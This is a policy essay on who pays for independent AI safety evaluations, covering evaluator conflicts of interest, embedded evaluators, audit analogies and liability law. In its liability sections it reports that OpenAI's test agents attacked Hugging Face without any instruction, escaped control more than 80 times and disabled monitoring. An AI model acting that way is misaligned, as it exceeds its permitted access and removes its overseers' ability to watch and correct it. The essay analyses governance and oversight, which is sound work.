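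Hendrycks stood to gain if more companies had to buy evaluations, but Gray Swan has another conflict of interest that has received less attention. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan evaluates OpenAI, whose system cards are among those that cite the firm's tests. The tests may be entirely sound, but readers of those system cards need to know about Kolter's board seat to judge how independent the tests are.

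## What happens when the evaluated company pays

A developer that pays for its own evaluation can get a more favourable result even if nobody lies. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that any honest evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. A single evaluator will miss it 30% of the time. But a developer that hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report will have a clean one unless all three find the ability, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The other 66% of the time, the public will read that a competent outsider found nothing. This assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Real evaluators share methods and would often miss the same things, so hiring several would help the developer less.

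Developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. For example, an evaluator hired to test the public product won't examine a stronger model that the company uses only internally.

A compulsory audit can have little effect if its scope is narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for "Null Compliance" (2024) and found published audits from only 18.

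Evaluators of frontier models have especially strong reason to hope for repeat business, because they have few possible customers. A client can also reward its evaluator by buying other services from it. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee by auditing honestly. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

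### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many of its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013).

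The sample was 473 plants. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called backchecks.
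- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the backchecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke). Backchecks put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its own audits.

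Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors or replacing private auditors with nonprofits.

The trial changed four things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered on its own. Some of the improvement surely came from the backchecks, which are also the hardest part to copy in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney again, but a second evaluator can't repeat a test like Zero Energy unless the developer grants access. A pool that pays evaluators but can't get others the access to check their work would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

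### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to earn their money from investors. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or were of lower quality, where it had the most to gain from being generous. This pattern is hard to explain without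 the change in who paid, though the study wasn't a randomised trial.

The agencies later rated securities built from American home loans. Many of these securities came from a small number of banks, and a bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could take its business to another. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). The agencies had also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so some of those ratings would have been wrong no matter who paid.

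These ratings were public, but investors often couldn't check the underlying loans, and many relied on the ratings because checking was so difficult. Readers of a published AI evaluation that the developer paid for would be in a similar position unless they also learned a good deal about the method.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, which is whether models pursue the aims their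 developers intend.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These figures are expected investments, not contract prices. Anthropic's share alone is about 14 times the donations METR raised in its record six months.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. This was candid but slightly overstated, because developers already had a small pooled fund for safety research. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Even without a new funding source, it could have settled who would publish the findings before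 choosing a supplier.

The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and Accenture would have the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The companies also formed a joint business group, planned to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments, and agreed to invest in a centre for designing more.

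Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation work. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would add only about 0.3%. It would therefore depend less on this income than a small evaluator with one big customer. The rest of its relationship with Anthropic is more worrying, because Accenture earns money by persuading other companies to use Claude, and a report that Claude was dangerous would make that harder.

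Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore has less reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival. But it has a reason to reassure customers about AI models in general, and a second evaluator with the same kind of business wouldn't correct for that.

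### METR's unpaid work at Anthropic

Four weeks later, Anthropic began giving similar access to METR, whose donors pay for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees received access and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

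| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| Other ties to Anthropic | Large customer, joint products, staff trained on Claude | Free model access, social ties between staff |
| Control over publication | No settled standard when the work was announced | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions |

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

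Another review appeared five days after the October announcement, but METR had agreed to do it before the announcement and on worse terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, and Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic didn't redact anything. Its feedback led to minor wording changes and an improvement to the method, but METR kept all its conclusions.

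In November, METR published a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of ability meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

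In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report explains that METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

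Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked, but removed a great deal from the assessment based on deeper access. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen much less that was worth hiding. Deeper access lets an evaluator reach better conclusions, but readers may have to take more of the reasoning on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could at least check whether the redactions had made the public version misleading.

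METR kept its access after its February criticism, which is encouraging. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised in September to embed evaluators and named METR as an example, so dropping METR would have been awkward. A less prominent evaluator would have had less protection.

### How nonprofits depend on developers

Nonprofits can take developers' money too, and FrontierMath showed that this can go badly. Epoch AI launched this benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 without telling the public that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. In the announcement, OpenAI advertised a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%.

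It then emerged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. It was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said it should have insisted on being able to tell contributors.

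There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had earlier reported a higher score, using a different version with more computing power. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI was a client. But OpenAI's payment had affected what Epoch told the public and its own contributors, and Epoch's nonprofit status had not prevented that.

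Donations can also tie a nonprofit indirectly to a developer's interests. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, Epoch's biggest donor, are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz has reportedly moved a large stake into a nonprofit vehicle. That would reduce his personal interest in Anthropic's success, but the money available for charity would still depend on the company's value. Jane Street, where some of METR's donors work, has also invested in Anthropic.

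Funding from a donor who owns shares in Anthropic is a weaker influence than a direct payment from the company. The donor may care far more about preventing a disaster than about a small change in the company's value, and may support evaluators for that reason. Readers of an Epoch or METR report about Anthropic would still want to know about the shares, just as readers of a drug trial would want to know that its sponsor owned part of the manufacturer.

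A developer can also punish an evaluator it doesn't pay, by withholding access to its next model. Listed companies do something similar to the financial analysts who follow them. William Mayew, in "Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls" (2008), found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question. The companies didn't pay these analysts, but the analysts needed the information to do their jobs.

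An evaluator that knows it depends on a developer's goodwill may phrase a finding more gently or postpone a difficult question, even if the developer has never threatened it. These choices are hard to detect in a published report, so the absence of public disputes isn't good evidence that evaluators feel free to criticize developers. METR's critical reviews are better evidence, though METR is unusually well funded and has a public reputation to protect.

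### What AEF-1 and the open letter require

Evaluators have tried to set some rules themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Its AEF-1 standard lists minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators use a checklist to report details such as shares in the developer or its competitors, and whether anyone on the team works for either. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and SecureBio were also early adopters.

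On the same day as the Accenture announcement, the forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.
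- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off the money.
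- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do comparable work.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to break the first condition, unless one reads "significant" very generously. An ordinary fee from the developer would not break it. A specialist firm could meet every condition even if Anthropic paid its entire fee, as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings and the firm could count on being paid after a bad report. The signatories include people whose companies sell evaluations to developers, and a stricter condition would have excluded some of them.

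The letter would probably also have allowed many of the redactions in METR's November assessment. A developer can easily describe details that could speed up a competitor as critical intellectual property, and it knows best which details those are. The time limit is the stronger protection, because outsiders could eventually judge the conclusion if the evidence had to be released within a year.

The employment question in AEF-1 has a more obvious gap, because it covers only people who work for a developer while evaluating it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this misses people who have just left, recently finished consulting work or are hoping for a job. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question. A former OpenAI employee worked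 on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but did not appear in its checklist. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Goodfire could help an investor by reporting harshly on OpenAI or please a client by reporting leniently. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't address evaluators' hope of future access.

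His examples show that the connections exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. METR itself disclosed the job discussions, which the question did not cover. Some of the gaps would also be easy to close. A few extra lines in AEF-1 could cover the past four years and job offers, and evaluators could bar anyone who is discussing a job with a developer from helping to assess that developer. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, had already recommended a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

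A long waiting period would be a problem in a field this short of people, because many of those who understand how developers train frontier models learned it by working for them. Excluding them for four years might leave evaluators who have no ties to the industry but miss what an insider would notice. A disclosure rule doesn't have that drawback, and a short waiting period for whoever signs off on the conclusions would reduce it considerably.

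### Can an invited evaluator be a check?

Some critics think better disclosure would not solve the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from evaluating Anthropic.

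Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The comparison is helpful for understanding their access, but it overstates their power. A bank supervisor works for the state and has legal authority, so the bank can't remove the supervisor. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR can't order it to delay a model. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, which is easier under the new terms than it was when Anthropic had the right to block publication.

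Campaigners for much stricter AI laws object more broadly that testing is useful only if someone must act on a bad result, and that voluntary testing takes time away from winning laws that would force companies to act. They also think it reverses the burden of proof, because a company can carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. In the meantime, they argue, evaluators who need the company's cooperation lend it credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology has a milder worry that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

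Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists, and that the EU and several American states have passed AI laws since evaluators began their work. They also argue that people move between regulators and industry in finance too, because few others have the expertise. In their view, critics should judge evaluators by their decisions rather than their friendships.

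The defenders are right that a law needs workable tests, but once companies have a legal reason to want a pass, somebody has to pay to keep the tests reliable. In Gujarat, the law already required audits before the trial, but the factories paid for them, and the audits wrongly cleared most of the plants over the particulate limit.

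## How legal liability could move the cost to developers

Liability could change what developers want from an evaluation as well as who pays for it. The factories in Gujarat wanted a pass from their auditors, but a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to want an accurate test, because fixing a flaw is often cheaper than compensating the people it hurts.

### Why developers should pay, and why they might not

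Even if everyone agreed that developers should pay for evaluations as a matter of fairness and good policy, developers might still not pay, because whether they do depends on their incentives.

The fairness argument for liability is that developers create the risk and keep the profit, while strangers bear much of the danger. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972) that people owe compensation when they impose much greater risks on others than those others impose on them. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but an AI developer whose agents might attack a hospital's network endangers the hospital much more than the hospital endangers the developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a similar position in a lawsuit against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable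 Relief* argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "the dangers posed by AI companies' unsafe experiments".

A practical argument also comes from Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A developer can retrain a model, add safeguards or delay a release. The hospital can do none of these, although it can improve its own security.

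One objection is that AI also benefits people who pay nothing for it, so a company that has to pay for all the harm it does may do too little of something useful. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every harm, but a weak one to making them pay for a test. Another objection is that developers will pass the cost on to their customers. They probably will, but then the people who use a risky product will at least pay for the risk.

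None of this gives a developer a reason to pay for an evaluation. Skipping the evaluation would have to cost the developer more than buying it.

### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if its failure to take reasonable care caused it. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. American courts have long applied strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

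The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk while the attendant who should have been aboard was away. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

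*B* < *P* × *L*.

Economists usually apply the formula by comparing the cost of a precaution with the amount it reduces the expected loss. A careful developer would therefore buy a $5 million evaluation if it reduced the expected loss by more than $5 million.

In "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that either rule can lead a company to take the right amount of care if courts work perfectly. Strict liability has the advantage of also making the company consider whether it should be doing something so dangerous at all. A careful company has no reason to consider this under negligence, because it owes nothing for the harm that remains.

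Developers evaluate a model to find out how much care it needs before they decide how much to take. Shavell's "Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk" (1992) analyses the incentive to gather such information. Strict liability gives a company good reason to investigate, since it will pay for harm from risks it failed to discover. Under negligence, a company can protect itself by knowing little if courts ask only whether it acted sensibly on what it knew, but not if they also ask whether it should have found out more.

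### What a $5 million evaluation is worth to a developer

Suppose that a developer releases one model a year. One model in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so the average yearly chance is 1%. A $5 million evaluation finds 40% of these flaws in time to fix them, which reduces the chance to 0.6%. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $60 million, and society gains $40 million. (These numbers are invented.)

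The developer's own gain is smaller, because some victims will never sue, others will lose in court, and many will settle for less than the harm they suffered. The table shows how the developer's decision depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for under strict liability.

| Share of harm the developer expects to bear | Expected liability without the evaluation | Expected liability with it | Saving | Saving minus the $5 million price |
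|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | –$3 million |
| 12.5% | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 50% | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $35 million |

The developer breaks even on the evaluation if it expects to pay for 12.5% of the harm. At 5%, it doesn't buy the evaluation, even though the benefit to society is eight times the price. It wouldn't buy a perfect evaluation at that price either, because its total expected liability at 5% is only $5 million a year.

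A negligence rule can make the evaluation worth buying at a lower share. If a court would treat this evaluation as sufficient care, buying it would remove all of the developer's liability instead of 40%, and the break-even share would fall to 5%. This advantage depends on the developer knowing in advance what a court will accept. It disappears if courts make a careless company pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused.

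The figures so far leave out the cost of fixing the flaw. If a fix costs $100 million, perhaps because it delays the release, and 4% of the developer's models need one, fixes will cost the developer an average of $4 million a year. That raises the break-even share under strict liability from 12.5% to 22.5%.

The cost of a fix also affects how a developer responds when an evaluation finds a flaw. If a flaw has an expected harm of $1 billion and the developer bears 5% of this, it expects to lose $50 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend $100 million on a fix. Even if a nonprofit evaluated the model for free and told the developer about the flaw, the developer would still save money by releasing the model as it is. Bad publicity or a regulator might change its decision, but only if the public hears about the flaw or the regulator has the power to act.

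### When the harm is larger than the company

Now suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the developer has $50 billion in assets. With the same probabilities, the evaluation reduces expected harm by $4 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it gains at most 0.4% of $50 billion, or $200 million, from the reduction. It would still buy the $5 million evaluation, but not a $500 million safety programme with the same effect, even though society would gain eight times what the programme cost.

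Shavell called this "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), after the lawyers' term for someone who can't pay what a court orders. The problem can also distort a developer's choice of what to test. Suppose two evaluations have the same price. One cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $40 million to society. The other cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.05 points, which is worth $500 million. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes, but can pay at most $50 billion, gains $40 million from the first evaluation and only $25 million from the second. It will therefore choose the first, even though the second is worth far more to society.

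According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic has warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

Courts can't collect full damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that they could instead add punitive damages to smaller cases in which the same carelessness might have caused such a disaster. In the trillion-dollar example without an evaluation, the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $950 billion in harm that it can't pay for, which is an expected $9.5 billion a year. If the same carelessness caused a minor incident every other year, a court would have to add $19 billion to the damages each time to restore the developer's full incentive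 to be careful.

American courts are unlikely to go that far under present law. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the minor incident did $10 million of damage, the limit would usually be around $90 million. Weil's idea would give developers a reason to take warnings seriously, but it would probably need new legislation.

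### Proving that a model caused the harm

Liability works best when it is clear who was harmed, how, and by whom. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in which authors could identify pirated copies of their own books. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount. Most harms safety evaluators test for would be much harder to trace.

A claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a new model helps hackers and serious attacks rise from 100 a year to 140, the chance that any one attack happened because of the model is 40 in 140, or about 29%. If nothing distinguishes the extra attacks from the others, every victim will lose in court, and the developer will pay nothing for the 40 extra attacks.

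Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, but she couldn't identify the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court allowed her to claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, partly because they had all made the drug to the same formula. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a court might be reluctant to hold every developer liable for an attack that only one model could have assisted.

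When a criminal uses a model to harm someone, the developer can argue that the criminal is to blame and that the same information was available elsewhere. Liability is therefore a weak source of funding for tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Causation is easier to prove when an autonomous agent causes harm on its own than when a person misuses a model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, no customer had asked them to. Developers also have detailed logs of what their agents do. Liability may therefore do more to fund tests of whether agents stay under control than to fund tests of misuse.

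"Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (Shavell, 1984) compares holding companies liable for harm with regulating them in advance. Liability is more attractive when companies know more about the risk than the government does, and regulation is when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a good argument for using both.

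### What counts as reasonable care

A developer accused of negligence might reply that nobody else in the industry runs the test it skipped. Judge Hand rejected this kind of defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he wrote his formula. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided by hearing the weather forecast on working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand still found these two at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

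This reasoning can apply to an AI evaluation only if the evaluation exists. When a nonprofit or government institute publishes a good method, developers can use it without paying to invent it, which lowers *B* in Hand's terms. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't have known. Donors and taxpayers who fund this work may therefore be paying for the standards by which courts will later judge companies.

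Until courts have decided more cases, though, developers can only guess what courts will accept. A company that is unsure may be extra careful, or it may decide that spending more on tests won't change the verdict. But if a court or legislature lists the evaluations that count as reasonable care, developers have little legal reason to pay for any others, and the list can become outdated because AI models change faster than legal standards do.

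### The EU's product liability law

The European Union makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, which avoids the argument over reasonable care. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, while an older directive still covers earlier ones. American developers can't avoid the new directive by staying in America, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the importer of a foreign product, or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, may also be liable.

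Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In a very complex case, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. Claimants don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to win. A developer also remains responsible for software updates it controls, and it owes no less for a defect if a hacker contributed to the damage.

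A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by choosing not to test for a flaw that others know how to find. This is Shavell's solution to the ignorance problem. Published evaluation methods make the defence harder to use.

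Under the law, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't have claimed after the July attack. The models that attacked it were also experimental ones that OpenAI had not released.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims bring fault-based cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Harm that AI agents cause during testing has revived the debate (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to bring the rules back. In October, one Green member said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability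 rules*).

EU countries also have to write the product liability directive into their own laws. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. No court has applied the new rules to a frontier model, so claims about their effect on developers' spending are still predictions.

The directive does little about insolvency. It forbids countries to cap what a manufacturer owes, but a bankrupt company can't pay what it owes anyway. Countries may set up funds for victims, preferably without public money. Such a fund would compensate victims without making companies that might go bankrupt any more careful.

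### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without enough oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

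Bonta's case relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not claim damages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

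The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each time the company made a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual items such as brochures.

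A court order could matter more than damages. If a judge required OpenAI to test and monitor its agents better, OpenAI would have to pay for that work even if it saw little value in the evaluations. The order might not require outside evaluators or published results.

Four nonprofits filed a broader case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also asks for court orders rather than damages. Most of the evidence in its opening pages comes from the developers, including a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms, the warning to investors about insurance, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is about a 25% chance of AI going very badly.

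### Why companies keep their findings private

Both cases give developers a reason to disclose less. Bonta uses OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have less evidence against a company that had published neither.

A finding creates legal risk for a developer because it shows what the company knew. It makes the harm foreseeable, and ignoring it can look reckless. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). That accusation depends on the warnings having existed. Studying a risk can also count against a company with jurors. In an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, reported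 in W. Kip Viscusi's "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000), a company that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it fared worse than one that had done no analysis.

In the earlier example, the developer that expects to bear 50% of a $10 billion harm gains $15 million from the evaluation if it keeps the report private. If publishing would help victims win and raise the developer's expected share to 60%, its gain would fall to $9 million. The evaluation would still be worth buying, but publishing it would cost the developer $6 million and bring it nothing in return.

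Requiring publication would solve the problem for this developer, but it could make matters worse for one with less at stake. A developer with a 15% share gains $1 million from a private evaluation. If it had to publish and its share rose to 18%, it would lose $800,000, so it would not test. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell analysed this trade-off in "Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks" (2012). Compulsory disclosure makes existing information more useful to customers, but companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves. In their model, strict liability removes the trade-off because the company pays for the harm whether or not it disclosed the risk. In a real court, though, disclosure still helps the victim prove the case.

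The best evidence of how companies respond to the threat of lawsuits comes from cybersecurity. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security firm Mandiant to investigate, then argued that the report was legally confidential. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to write no final report, leave out recommendations for improving security, or keep their conclusions from most of the client's staff. Fear of lawsuits led companies to pay for outside experts but also kept the companies from learning all they could from those experts.

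AI developers could likewise hire an evaluator through a law firm, ask for a spoken briefing, and fix what they could. Liability would then have moved the cost to the company that created the risk and might have made the model safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from the evaluation.

Secrecy has risks too. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents, and Bonta uses the difference as evidence that the company misled people. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger it knows of. Both risks give developers more reason to tell people about a hazard, which can take one sentence, than to publish an evaluation that people can check.

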